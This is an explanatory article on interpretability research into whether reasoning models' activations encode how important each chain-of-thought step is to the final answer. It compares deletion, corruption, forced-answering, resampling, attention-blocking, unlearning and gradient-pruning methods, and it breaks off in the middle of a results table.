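# What reasoning models encode about the importance of their own steps

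## Reasoning models, their written steps and the question

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. On hard mathematics problems, a chain may contain hundreds of sentences in which the model plans, calculates, rechecks results and starts again. People read these chains to check answers, locate mistakes and look for signs of misconduct. For all of these purposes, it matters which parts of the text led to the answer, but a chain rarely includes that information explicitly.

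Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, show a short chain of reasoning from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In the problem, Chandler wants a 500-dollar mountain bike. He has 50, 35 and 15 dollars in birthday money and earns 16 dollars a week. The model adds the gifts to get 100, subtracts to find that he still needs 400, and divides 400 by 16 to get 25 weeks. Then it writes "Wait, let me double-check that division", subtracts 160 from 400 to get 240, calculates that 240 is 16 times 15, and arrives at 25 again. To a reader, the division seems to produce the answer and the second pass seems only to check it, because the model had already written the answer.

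Such impressions can be wrong. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) examine two lines from a much longer chain on a geometry problem. The model writes "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and, some way further on, "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". Both look like routine second-guessing. The researchers regenerated the rest of the chain many times from each point and counted how often the model reached its original, correct answer. The line about the setup did not change the probability of reaching that answer, while the one about point A, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

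Researchers call the units of a chain steps, and usually divide the chain at the ends of sentences, or sometimes at blank lines. Bogdan and Macar, who study the sentences that steer a chain towards its answer, chose the sentence because a chain has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens (the word-pieces that a model handles) and because a sentence often states a single proposition. A step is important if removing or altering it changes the answer under a stated test, though studies use different tests. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call a step decorative if it looks like reasoning but has almost no measured effect on the answer. One of their examples is a line that begins "Check:" and goes back over algebra that has just reduced a trigonometric expression to cot *x*.

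The question is whether a model's internal numbers differ in some consistent way between when it writes a line that will turn out to matter and when it writes one that will not.

### Tokens, activations and what a step can contain

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for instance, needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, point out. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two components. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron transforms the information at a single position. Both components write their results by addition. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the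 vector after layer ℓ as

*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ − 1) + *a*(ℓ) + *m*(ℓ),

where *a* is what attention adds and *m* is what the multilayer perceptron adds. These vectors, one for each layer at each token, are the model's activations.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Generating a thousand tokens takes a thousand runs, and each run depends only on the network's fixed weights and the text so far. In practice, the software stores the activations of earlier tokens to save time, but recomputing them would produce the same numbers. *State over Tokens* (2025) therefore treats reasoning text as an external store of computational state. The text holds what the next run needs, which may be much less than a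 full account of the previous run.

These models use causal attention, which means that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The activations at the twelfth sentence of a chain therefore depend only on the problem and the first twelve sentences. The same sentence in two places will generally have different activations, because different text precedes it.

Because of causal attention, a step's activations also cannot reflect how the model later uses the step. In the bicycle chain, for example, the model writes the equation 16*w* = 400 before the division that uses it. A step's importance depends partly on what follows, so any information about it in the step's own activations must be something like a prediction. This limit applies only to measurements at the step's own tokens, because activations at later tokens can draw on both the step and everything the model has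 done with it since.

In a model with 30 layers and 4,000 numbers per vector, a sentence of 20 tokens produces 2.4 million numbers, too many to read by eye.

### What a probe shows

The usual tool for the search is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and turns the result into a prediction. To build a probe for step importance, researchers use an outside test to label a set of steps as important or removable. They fit the probe's weights on most of the steps and score it on the rest. With equal numbers of both labels, guessing scores 50%. If the probe does clearly better than that on the held-out steps, the activations contain decodable information about the label, meaning information that correlates with the label and that a classifier can extract.

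That is a modest result, and people have often read more into it. Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), notes that researchers have taken good scores as a sign of the quality of the activations, the readability of the information in them, or how easily it can be extracted, but that it is less obvious what the scores show. Barez and colleagues describe several ways a high score can mislead. The probe may have found a correlate of the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. A flexible enough probe may fit noise. The property may also be present in the activations but unused by later layers, since activations can retain information from earlier processing.

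To check whether a probe has merely memorised its examples, researchers can train the same kind of probe on random labels and compare the scores. The two scores are sometimes close. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a case from Voita and Titov in which the probe scored 97.5% on the real labels and 91.9% on the random ones.

Leftovers are a different kind of problem. Refining the probe won't expose them, because even a perfect probe can detect a property that the model ignores. The same paper describes how Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's activations, measured how its behaviour changed, and concluded that a property's probing score did not track its importance to the task.

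### Why use takes an intervention

To show that a model uses some information, a researcher has to change that information inside the model and see whether the behaviour changes. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes two experiments on a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. In the first, probes recovered the state of the board from the network's activations with low error. In the second, researchers edited the activations to correspond to a different board, and the predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal on it. Only the second experiment is evidence that the network's predictions depend on the board information.

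Interventions come in several forms. Elazar and colleagues' method, amnesic probing, deletes information: if *w* is the direction in activation space that a probe relies on, the researcher replaces each activation *h* with

*h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*,

which leaves nothing along *w* for later layers to pick up. Activation patching copies information from one run into another. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in": move the right activation from the first run into the second, and the model's completion changes from Rome to Paris.

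Steering adds information by replacing *h* with *h* + α*v* while the model runs, where *v* is a direction the researcher picks and α sets the strength of the change. A common choice for *v* is the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples. For step importance, the groups would be steps that affect the answer and steps that do not. The researcher would then check whether steering makes the model rely on a step that it would not otherwise use.

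Barez and colleagues explicitly acknowledge that these experiments have limits too. If a behaviour persists after a deletion, the model may have kept a second copy of the information elsewhere. If steering works, the added vector may have changed several things at once, or produced the behaviour through a path that the model does not normally use. Successful steering therefore shows that the network responds to a direction when it is altered, but leaves open whether that direction determines the behaviour in an ordinary run.

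### Three questions that run together

Researchers can ask three questions about the line about point A. The first is whether the line affects the answer, which they settle by deleting the line, garbling it, or regenerating the chain from that point. The second is whether the activations at the line carry information about how large its effect will be, which they can study with a probe. The third is whether the model uses that information, for instance by giving the line more weight in what it computes next. Researchers have to answer this one by altering the activations while leaving the text unchanged.

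Answering yes to one of these questions does not answer the other two. A step may matter a great deal because of something the model happens to write two sentences later, in which case the activations at that step may hold no sign of its importance. In other cases, the activations may hold such a sign but the model may not use it.

Deleting a sentence and steering an activation are both causal experiments, so it is easy to confuse what they show. Deleting a sentence can show that the sentence matters, but not whether the model has an internal signal of importance or uses one. The verb "knows", which appears in the title of the paper by Nikankin and colleagues, invites similar confusion because it suggests both that the model contains information about which steps are important and that it can use that information. A probe can support only the first of these claims.

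### What "unverbalized" means

Information is unverbalized if the text does not state it. Models put some of their internal assessments into words. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) calls remarks such as "Wait, is that correct?" epistemic verbalization, and argues that a model's internal doubt starts to influence its reasoning once it is written down, because later tokens can build on it. That seems too strong as a general rule, since attention gives later positions access to earlier activations as well as to the words. Doubt also differs from importance, because a chain can include many remarks about possible errors without any indication of which lines the answer depends on.

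Information that a text doesn't state may still be recoverable from it. For example, the number 8,633 doesn't show its factors, but anyone can work out that they are 89 and 97. Similarly, a model's activations are determined by its fixed weights and the text so far, so anyone who has both the model and the text can compute them. *Before the Choice* (2026) argues that the hidden states of deterministic models hold no new knowledge beyond the complete input, and that researchers should study how a model organises the information and whether it uses it. Pimentel and colleagues had proved a version of this for BERT, an earlier language model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They showed that BERT's activations for a sentence cannot provide more information about a grammatical property than the sentence itself.

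The theorem covers what information is available in principle, but not how much effort it takes to extract. A property may be easy to read from activations and very hard to work out from words, which matters in practice to anyone who has only the words. But this difference always depends on the reader. In a summary of their work, Nikankin and colleagues describe importance as encoded "without surfacing in the tokens themselves". The safe interpretation is that the text does not state importance explicitly and that the readers they tried could not reliably infer it, though a better reader might.

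### Four readings of the evidence

Researchers have studied step importance with probes, edits to the text and steering. The results have at least four possible explanations, some of which could be true together. The model may estimate, as it writes a step, how much the answer will depend on it. A direction in the activations may control whether later computation uses the step. The activations may instead record how settled the answer is, with importance decodable only because steps tend to matter less once the model has committed to an answer. Or the model may not represent importance at all, and the probes may be picking up features of the wording or of the procedure that produced the labels.

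## How experiments decide that a step matters

Researchers get the labels for a probe of step importance by experimenting on the chain of thought, and the choice of experiment strongly affects which steps rank as most important.

A school orders 12 boxes of 15 pencils. On arrival, 47 pencils are broken, and the supplier takes back 9 of the broken ones. How many unbroken pencils does the school have? A model writes:

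1. The 9 returned pencils were already broken, so I only need the total minus the 47.
2. 12 × 15 = 180.
3. 180 − 47 = 133.
4. Check: 133 + 47 = 180, which is right.
5. The answer is 133.

A researcher could delete one sentence, leave the other four in place and ask the model for the answer. Or they could keep the sentence but put an error into it. They could also cut the chain off just before and just after the sentence, make the model answer immediately each time, and compare the two answers (forced answering). Or they could have the model repeatedly write new endings from those two points and compare the answers they reach (resampling). The numbers below are invented for illustration, but they are plausible for a small model. Each is the percentage-point change in how often the model answers 133.

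| Sentence | Removal: fall after deletion | Corruption: fall after an error | Forced answering: rise with the sentence | Resampling: rise with the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Plan | 0 | 1 | 8 | 35 |
| 2. Product | 1 | 2 | 22 | 1 |
| 3. Subtraction | 1 | 4 | 37 | 2 |
| 4. Check | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Answer | 3 | 70 | 1 | 0 |

Deleting any one sentence has almost no effect, partly because the number 133 appears in three of them. An error in sentence 5 has a large effect, since small models tend to copy the last answer in the text. Under forced answering, the subtraction matters most because the model cannot reliably do both sums without writing them out. Under resampling, the plan in sentence 1 matters most. The model nearly always gets the arithmetic right when the plan is there, but without it often subtracts the 9 returned pencils as well and ends at 124.

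A probe trained on the corruption column would learn to find answer lines, while one trained on the resampling column would learn to find plans. Both might score well, and researchers could then report from either result that activations encode importance.

### Deleting a step, and the problem of redundancy

Several of these tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model used its chain at all. They cut chains short, inserted mistakes, reworded the text and replaced it with rows of dots. The chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems and less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Their chains averaged four sentences, and they scored whole tasks, not individual sentences.

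Later researchers deleted single steps from much longer chains. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) used chains from four models working on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and had a judge model give an answer after each deletion. At every level of difficulty, more than 90% of steps could be individually deleted without changing the judge's answer. The few steps that did change it were spread across the intermediate levels rather than concentrated at the hardest.

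*Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) gives lower figures, and there the redundant share did depend on difficulty, at 58% on easy problems and 34% on hard ones. It also depended on the unit, at 33% with coarse paragraphs and 51% with sentences, presumably because a paragraph is more likely to contain something the model needs. The two papers' figures probably differ because a search for a minimal core looks for steps that can be removed together, whereas the MATH-500 experiment only required that each step could be removed while all the others were still there.

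That difference is the redundancy problem. Suppose that two steps each carry the answer. Delete either one and the model reads the answer from the other, so both score zero, although the model fails if both are missing. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) puts this in terms of information. A step *s*ᵢ is necessary if

*I*(*s*ᵢ ; *y* | *x*, all other steps) > 0,

which means that it carries information about the answer *y* beyond what the question *x* and the rest of the chain already provide. If two sentences both state the result, the quantity is zero for each of them. The paper also observes that if a model has *k* independent routes to the answer, each sufficient alone, deleting one step can break at most 1/*k* of them. With four routes, three survive, and the answer may not move at all.

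Nikankin and colleagues report negative results from experiments that changed one step at a time and left the rest of the chain alone. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it, or replaced its activations with an average over ten unrelated chains. Deletion and filler generally disturbed the model more than the other two edits, but the effect was not concentrated at particular steps. They attribute the negative results to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps even when an important one is missing. Their main experiments instead keep a small set of steps, delete everything else, and test whether the set is sufficient.

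Deleting steps in pairs would reveal the simplest kind of redundancy, where two steps contain the same result. But a chain of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs, and deleting a pair would still leave one copy of a result that appears three times.

### Corrupting a step

When researchers delete a reasoning step, the model may recover the missing content from the question or from its own knowledge. Replacing the step with a false one tests whether the model relies on the content it reads. This test also detects copying, which researchers can easily mistake for reliance on the reasoning.

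Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, separated dependence on the last reasoning steps from dependence on the stated answer. The experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose solutions usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia corrupted a third of the chain at a time by swapping plus for minus and adding one to numbers. With Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, corrupting the final third cut accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia deleted only the answer line from the same 300 chains and corrupted the final third again, accuracy fell by just 4 points, so most of the original drop came from the answer line rather than the reasoning before it.

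A second experiment gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. Models of 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. A 14-billion-parameter model, Phi-4, did so in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in about 1%. The 70 in the pencil table would therefore fall to almost zero in a large enough model, even with the same chain. Garcia wants future studies to first ask the question without any chain, to record where the answer appears in the text, and to corrupt every position. Asking without a chain identifies problems so easy that no damage to the chain could matter.

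Replacing a step with text from elsewhere avoids having to invent errors. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced one step in each of 1,733 chains with equally long text from another chain and left everything else intact. It targeted steps that an earlier truncation test had suggested the model could do without. Accuracy changed by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The same swap at a neighbouring step lowered accuracy by 2 points, a real effect but a very small one for a step filled with irrelevant text. The exception was PrOntoQA, a logic benchmark in which steps depend tightly on one another, where replacing even the steps that had seemed unnecessary lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

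### Forced answering

Deletion and corruption keep the later text, with all its copies of earlier results. Forced answering throws the later text away. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, stopped a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model after each sentence, appended the words that introduce a final answer, and sampled 100 answers. They then compared the answers before and after each sentence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution *P* is from another, *Q*:

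*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*a*) log [*P*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers *a*. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match.

Forced answering measures what the model could answer if it had to stop at a given step. Sentences that carry out a computation scored highest, as one would expect, because the test gives the model no room to work and a plan cannot help until its calculations are done. Researchers also use forced answering to locate the commitment boundary, the step after which the forced answer stays essentially fixed. As a measure of importance, though, it assigns the importance to the sentence that completes a result, even if an earlier sentence made that result almost inevitable.

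### Resampling and thought anchors

Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish its reasoning. They chose ten competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each, with an average length of 144 sentences. For every sentence, they cut the chain just before it and generated 100 complete continuations, then did the same from just after it. Only the text after the cut could change. Comparing the two sets of answers measures the sentence's total effect on the answer, including its effect through the text the model writes afterwards.

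A plain comparison of the two sets has a flaw. Many continuations from before the cut begin with a sentence that means the same as *S*, so they say little about what would happen without it. The researchers convert *S* and its replacement *T* into vectors with a small language model and keep only the continuations in which the cosine similarity of the two is below 0.8, the median in their data. A sentence's counterfactual importance is then

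*D*( answers without *S*, given that *T* differs in meaning ‖ answers with *S* ).

In the pencil problem, suppose that 45 of the 100 replacements for sentence 1 put the same plan in other words and lead to 133 in 95% of cases, while the other 55 lead there in 31%. Together they give about 60%, so the plan seems to add 35 percentage points. Compared with only the 55 that differ in meaning, which are the ones the filter keeps, it adds 64. But the filter can leave only a few continuations to estimate from, and the researchers warn that the estimate becomes unreliable below about ten. Computation sentences are among the most affected, because the model tends to write the same calculation again.

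On this measure, sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked had more effect on the answer than sentences containing recalled facts or calculations. The ordering was the same in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers call the sentences with outsized influence thought anchors.

In one of the paper's examples, a model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three bits. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, 19, steadily declines. In sentence 13 the model proposes to convert the number to decimal first, and the share jumps. The paper prints five replacements for sentence 13, and the two that led to the right answer also set out to convert the number, one of them explicitly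 to decimal. Forced answering does not detect this jump at all, because at sentence 13 the model has not yet converted anything.

Du and colleagues use a simpler version of resampling, which they borrow from reinforcement learning. They call a step's importance its advantage,

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*),

where *V* is the probability of reaching the chosen answer from the text so far, *s*, and *Q* is the same probability once step *a* is in place. They do not filter by meaning. A step that the model would write in nearly every continuation therefore gets an advantage near zero, however much depends on it. A low score can mean that the step contributes nothing, or that the model was going to get there anyway.

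The other difficulty is noise. With 50 continuations and a true probability of one half, an estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 10. In a chain with hundreds of steps, many will appear to matter by chance. Du and colleagues therefore look for lasting shifts in the whole series of estimates. They call a step consequential only if there is at least a 95% chance that it changed the answer's probability by more than 10 percentage points, and few steps meet this criterion.

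Their results only partly match the finding about plans and doubts. When Qwen3-1.7B reasoned at length and got the answer right, steps that managed uncertainty and steps that did calculations were most often consequential. They used a smaller model, treated each block of text between blank lines as a step, and applied no filter, so it is hard to say which difference made calculation rank higher.

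### Measuring and blocking attention

Resampling takes a lot of compute, since a chain of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 continuations at 100 per sentence. Bogdan and colleagues also looked for signs of importance inside the model that take less compute to measure.

Each layer has many attention heads, each of which assigns its own weights to earlier tokens. The 14-billion-parameter model has 1,920 heads. For each head, the researchers averaged the weights over pairs of sentences and calculated how much attention each sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some, which the researchers named receiver heads, concentrate it on a few sentences. The researchers identified them by their kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest. Heads that scored high on half of the problems tended to score high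 on the other half (a correlation of 0.67).

The 16 most concentrated heads largely favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. Randomly chosen heads reach 0.45, so much of that agreement is not specific to receiver heads. To test whether receiver heads matter, the researchers switched off 512 of them, and accuracy on 32 problems fell from 64% to 28%. Switching off 512 other heads, drawn mostly at random from the same layers, reduced it to 37%. With 256 heads switched off, the figures were 49% and 53%, too close to tell apart. Receiver heads do seem to matter more than others, but the difference appeared only when a quarter of the model's heads were switched off.

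Attention weights alone do not show that a sentence has any effect. To test for one, the researchers left the text unchanged but blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how the token probabilities in each later sentence changed. Unlike resampling, this isolates direct influence and gives a map of which sentences depend on which. In the binary-digits chain, the map links the sentence that first gives the number's decimal value, 419,430, to the one 27 sentences later that confirms it. However, attention is never blocked this way in normal use, so part of the measured change may be a reaction to the blocking itself rather than to the missing content.

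### Fitting a model to many deletions

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, need access only to the probabilities that the model assigns to its text. Their method, AttriCoT, deletes parts of the question or the chain and records how likely each later sentence of the original chain remains. It then fits a linear causal model to the results. For a later sentence *t*,

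log *P*(*t*) ≈ γ + Σ α*x* + Σ β*z*,

where each *x* is 1 if a given part of the question is present and 0 if it is missing, each *z* does the same for an earlier step, and log *P*(*t*) is averaged over the tokens of the sentence. The coefficient β of a step is its importance for sentence *t*. The model generates nothing new, and a single pass over the shortened text scores all the later sentences at once. The cost is about one pass for each step and each part of the question.

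In its basic form, the method deletes one unit at a time. Without the optional penalty on large coefficients, each β is then just the drop in log probability when that step alone is missing, so the fit adds little. The method can again miss steps that back each other up, because deleting either one alone may do no harm. A variant that takes more compute adds an equal number of random double deletions. These could in principle reveal backups, but the equation has no term for cases where either of two steps is enough. If only the double deletion does harm, a linear fit to all the cases splits the loss between the two steps and wrongly predicts some harm from each single deletion.

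To compare methods, Wei and colleagues deleted the steps that each method ranked highest, up to 20% of them, and measured how much less likely the later sentence became. On GSM8K chains from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AttriCoT scored 231, and adding double deletions raised its score only to 232. The attention-blocking method scored 196, and language models asked to rank the steps from the text scored 136 at best. AttriCoT's advantage over attention blocking was smaller elsewhere, and it disappeared on logic puzzles with Qwen3-8B. The test also favours AttriCoT because it deletes steps and measures log probability, which is how AttriCoT ranks them.

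### Erasing a step from the weights

None of the tests described so far changes what the model knows. If a researcher deletes the sentence "copper conducts electricity" from a chain, the model still has that fact in its weights and can use it. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) argues that editing the text can therefore show only whether an answer is consistent with the chain, not whether the chain reflects what the model computes internally.

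They go after the weights instead. For each sentence, they briefly train the model to find that sentence less likely. They change only one weight matrix in each layer's multilayer perceptron, and train only on content words, so that the model does not lose the ability to write reasoning at all. Then they ask the question again without any chain. The score of step *i* is

*p*(original answer, before) − *p*(original answer, after unlearning *i*).

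As a control, the researchers asked the altered model 20 other questions from the same dataset, and on average about 95% or more of its answers stayed the same. Its scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

The study compared unlearning a step with inserting a mistake into the text, using four models and four multiple-choice datasets. For Llama-3-8B on a set of science questions, unlearning at least one step changed the answer in 40% of cases, while inserting mistakes changed it in 16%. Unlearning changed more answers in most comparisons, but for Phi-3 on questions that need several facts, it changed 22% of answers and mistakes changed 50%. People's ratings of how well each step supported the answer correlated only weakly with the unlearning scores (0.15).

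Unlike the other methods, this one measures whether the answer depends on the knowledge that a written sentence expresses. Tutek and colleagues use only problems on which the model gives the same answer with and without a chain, so the model never needs the sentence itself to reach its answer. They list three explanations for a null result: the erasure may have failed, the model may have a second valid route, or the chain may not describe how the model got its answer. They chose verbal questions partly because facts are easier to erase than arithmetic, so without further evidence there is little reason to expect the method to work on a step like "180 − 47 = 133".

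### How far the measures agree

*Thought Anchors* computes three measures on the same chains, which allows the fairest comparison between them. Sentences that receive more attention from receiver heads also tend to have more effect on later sentences under resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.22. Attention blocking and resampling both score pairs of sentences, and their scores have an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences less than five places apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the methods measure partly different things. The relationship is consistent, since it was positive in at least 18 of the 20 chains in both comparisons, but a correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. For example, self-checking sentences are among those that receiver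 heads attend to most, yet they have relatively little effect on the final answer.

JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the same methods to legal reasoning in a five-day project. They had models judge invented criminal cases, such as that of a man with 47 grams of cocaine who says he bought in bulk for his own use, and resampled the 18 cases on which the verdict varied most. Some sentences swung the verdict, and most of these recalled facts of the case rather than expressing plans or doubts. That makes sense if a verdict depends on which evidence the model brings up. It also suggests that the prominence of planning is partly specific to mathematics.

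When they compared the measures, the top sentences overlapped very little. This is weak evidence on its own, because they judged the overlap by eye in a few cases and used a 70-billion-parameter model for resampling but an 8-billion-parameter one for the dependencies between sentences. The one correlation they calculated, between attention and resampling, was 0.23, close to the figure for mathematics. They contrast their result with the "high" correlations in *Thought Anchors*, but the overall figures there were no higher, at 0.20 and 0.22.

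Redundancy also took another form in this project. When JeaniceK and colleagues hid one of the indictment's facts, the sentences that merely repeated it changed most. Later sentences could draw on the repetition, so the test could not reveal any real inference from the fact. They suggest hiding every restatement at once but ran out of time to try it.

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison that maps which steps the text presents as following from which. It defines 14 kinds of link, such as inferring a result from a premise or carrying out a plan. Pairs of annotators marked up 31 chains by hand and agreed closely, and language models then extended the scheme to 1,260 chains. In reasoning models, 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no path to the final answer on these maps, which is another sense in which a step can fail to matter.

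Lee and colleagues then checked whether attention blocking recovers the same links. On competition problems solved by the model QwQ-32B, attention-blocking scores predicted the links better than chance, but not significantly better than a rule that ignores the model and connects each step to the few steps just before it. Most of the apparent success came from how close together the linked steps were. In the legal project, each sentence also depended most on the one before it.

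The blocking scores may still be right, because annotators can mark only the dependencies that show in the wording. A sentence may depend on its neighbour for a variable name or a phrase that no annotator would count as a reason. But a researcher who wants to use such scores to describe the structure of the argument first has to show that they do better than ranking earlier sentences by how close they are.

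## The case that models hold an estimate of each step's importance

If a model estimates, while writing a step, how much its answer will depend on that step, a probe should be able to recover the estimate from the step's activations. The most detailed evidence that a probe can do this comes from Nikankin and colleagues (April 2026, revised in June). They ran five reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and the larger HARP (Human Annotated Reasoning Problems). The models were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, three DeepSeek models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Olmo-3-7B-Think.

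Deleting single steps had revealed very little, so the researchers deleted as many steps as they could from each chain while the model still reached the right answer. They labeled the remaining steps important and trained the probe on those labels, which means it learned to predict which steps would survive this procedure.

### When a shortened chain is good enough

A shortened chain *T* has to pass two tests. In the first, the researchers give the model the problem and the steps in *T*, append a phrase such as "So the answer is", and sample *K* = 5 answers. Sufficiency is the share of those answers that match the correct answer *y*:

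Sufficiency(*T*) = (1/*K*) Σ 1[*y*ₖ = *y*],

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *T* passes at 0.8, which means at least four correct answers out of five.

This is forced answering on a chain with gaps in it, and a useless chain could pass. For the pencil problem, the single line "The answer is 133" would be sufficient, because the model could copy it. The second test, attainability, therefore measures how likely the model would have been to write *T* in the first place. It uses perplexity,

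PPL = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token) ),

where *N* is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. With all perplexities measured given the problem,

Attainability(*T*) = 1 − [PPL(*T*) − PPL(full chain)] / [PPL(bare answer) − PPL(full chain)].

The full chain scores 1, and giving the correct answer straight after the problem scores 0. As an invented example, suppose the perplexity is 1.5 for the full chain and 21.5 for the bare answer. The threshold is again 0.8, so a shortened chain passes if its perplexity is at most 5.5.

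On MATH-500, attainability thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 gave similar results. At 0.99, more steps survived pruning, which the researchers attribute to the need to keep the text close to what the model would normally write. The sufficiency threshold is more worrying because it relies on only five samples. A shortened chain from which the model succeeds only 60% of the time will still produce four or more correct answers in about a third of tests, while one with a true success rate of 80% will fail about a quarter of them. Pruning repeats this test many times per chain, so some labels must be wrong by chance.

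### From 97 steps to 14

The researchers kept only chains that finished within 8,000 tokens, ended in the right answer and were necessary, meaning the model failed at least four times out of five when it had to answer without a chain. They then deleted what they call shortcut steps. A step is a shortcut if the model can answer from it alone, if it contains the correct answer in the box that marks a final result, or if it states an answer outright, as in "So the answer is -21".

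This rule removes more than announcements. In one GPT-OSS chain, the model adds up ten sums of arithmetic progressions and writes "1600\*55 - 780\*10 = 88,000 - 7,800 = 80,200". This is an ordinary calculation, but it ends in the answer, so the model could presumably copy the result from it. Without such lines, the model has to do the last calculation without writing it down, and often it can't. Of GPT-OSS's 3,578 HARP chains that were both necessary and correct, 2,430 were still sufficient after the shortcuts were removed. For each of the three DeepSeek models, only about a third were. The findings therefore apply to problems where the model can do the last calculation without writing it down.

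The researchers cut each remaining chain to what they call its sufficient prefix, the shortest opening stretch that passes both tests. This discards later checks and second solutions, which would otherwise fill the removable category with easy cases. GPT-OSS's chains on HARP average about 97 steps, of which the prefix covers about 62.

The next task is to find out which steps in the prefix influence which others. For an earlier step *s*ᵢ and a later step *s*ⱼ, the researchers calculate how much the probabilities of the later step's tokens would change if the vectors that represent the earlier step's words changed slightly:

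*I*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) = ‖ ∂( Σ *P*ₜ ) / ∂**E**ᵢ ‖.

The sum runs over the tokens *t* of the later step, **E**ᵢ contains the input vectors of the earlier step, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. One backward pass through the network gives the influence of every earlier step on one later step. Plain gradients shrink when a probability is already close to 1, so a result that the model copies forward with complete confidence may seem to have little influence. Integrated gradients, which are designed to avoid this problem, produced slightly smaller sets of surviving steps but took much more computation, so the problem does not seem to have mattered much here.

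The researchers then prune the steps in two stages. The first stage works backwards from the last step of the prefix. Suppose that step 62 gets 40% of its influence from step 58, 25% from step 41 and the rest in small amounts from many others. At a threshold of 0.3, step 58 alone meets the threshold, so the procedure keeps it and then looks at the steps that influenced it. At 0.6, the procedure also keeps step 41. The researchers start at 0.1 and raise the threshold by 0.1 at a time until the kept steps pass both tests. They label all other steps "removable".

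In the second stage, they rank the kept steps by their average influence on later steps and try deleting them one at a time, starting with the least influential. If the shorter chain still passes, they leave the step out. Otherwise they restore it and move it to the back of the queue to try again. They stop when no single step can be deleted without the chain failing, and they label the remaining steps, the core, "important".

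For GPT-OSS on HARP, this leaves roughly 14 important steps and 23 removable ones in a prefix of 62. The other 25 or so, deleted in the second stage, have no label. The model reached the answer without them, so they are also removable in the ordinary sense. Nikankin and colleagues left them out because they think importance is a matter of degree and wanted examples from both ends of the scale. That is a reasonable way to look for a signal, but it makes the probe's task easier than classifying every step of a chain would be.

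Two other features of the labels affect how to interpret a good probe score. A chain can have more than one core. If steps 20 and 35 both state the same intermediate result, the order of the deletions determines which one is labeled important. A step can also survive because of attainability rather than sufficiency. One of the listed important steps reads, in full, "Let's compute vectors." No answer depends on the content of that sentence. Perhaps the lines after it become too improbable without it, or an unlucky set of five samples led to its being kept.

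### How much the ranking helps

The researchers tested whether gradients are a good guide to importance by comparing the method with two alternatives. In one, they skipped the first stage and tried deleting the prefix's steps in random order. In the other, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to read the text, list the steps that do not contribute, and rank the others. A smaller core means the method found more steps that the model did not need. The table gives the average core size as a percentage of the prefix.

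| Model | HARP: gradients | HARP: random | HARP: Gemini | MATH-500: gradients | MATH-500: random | MATH-500: Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
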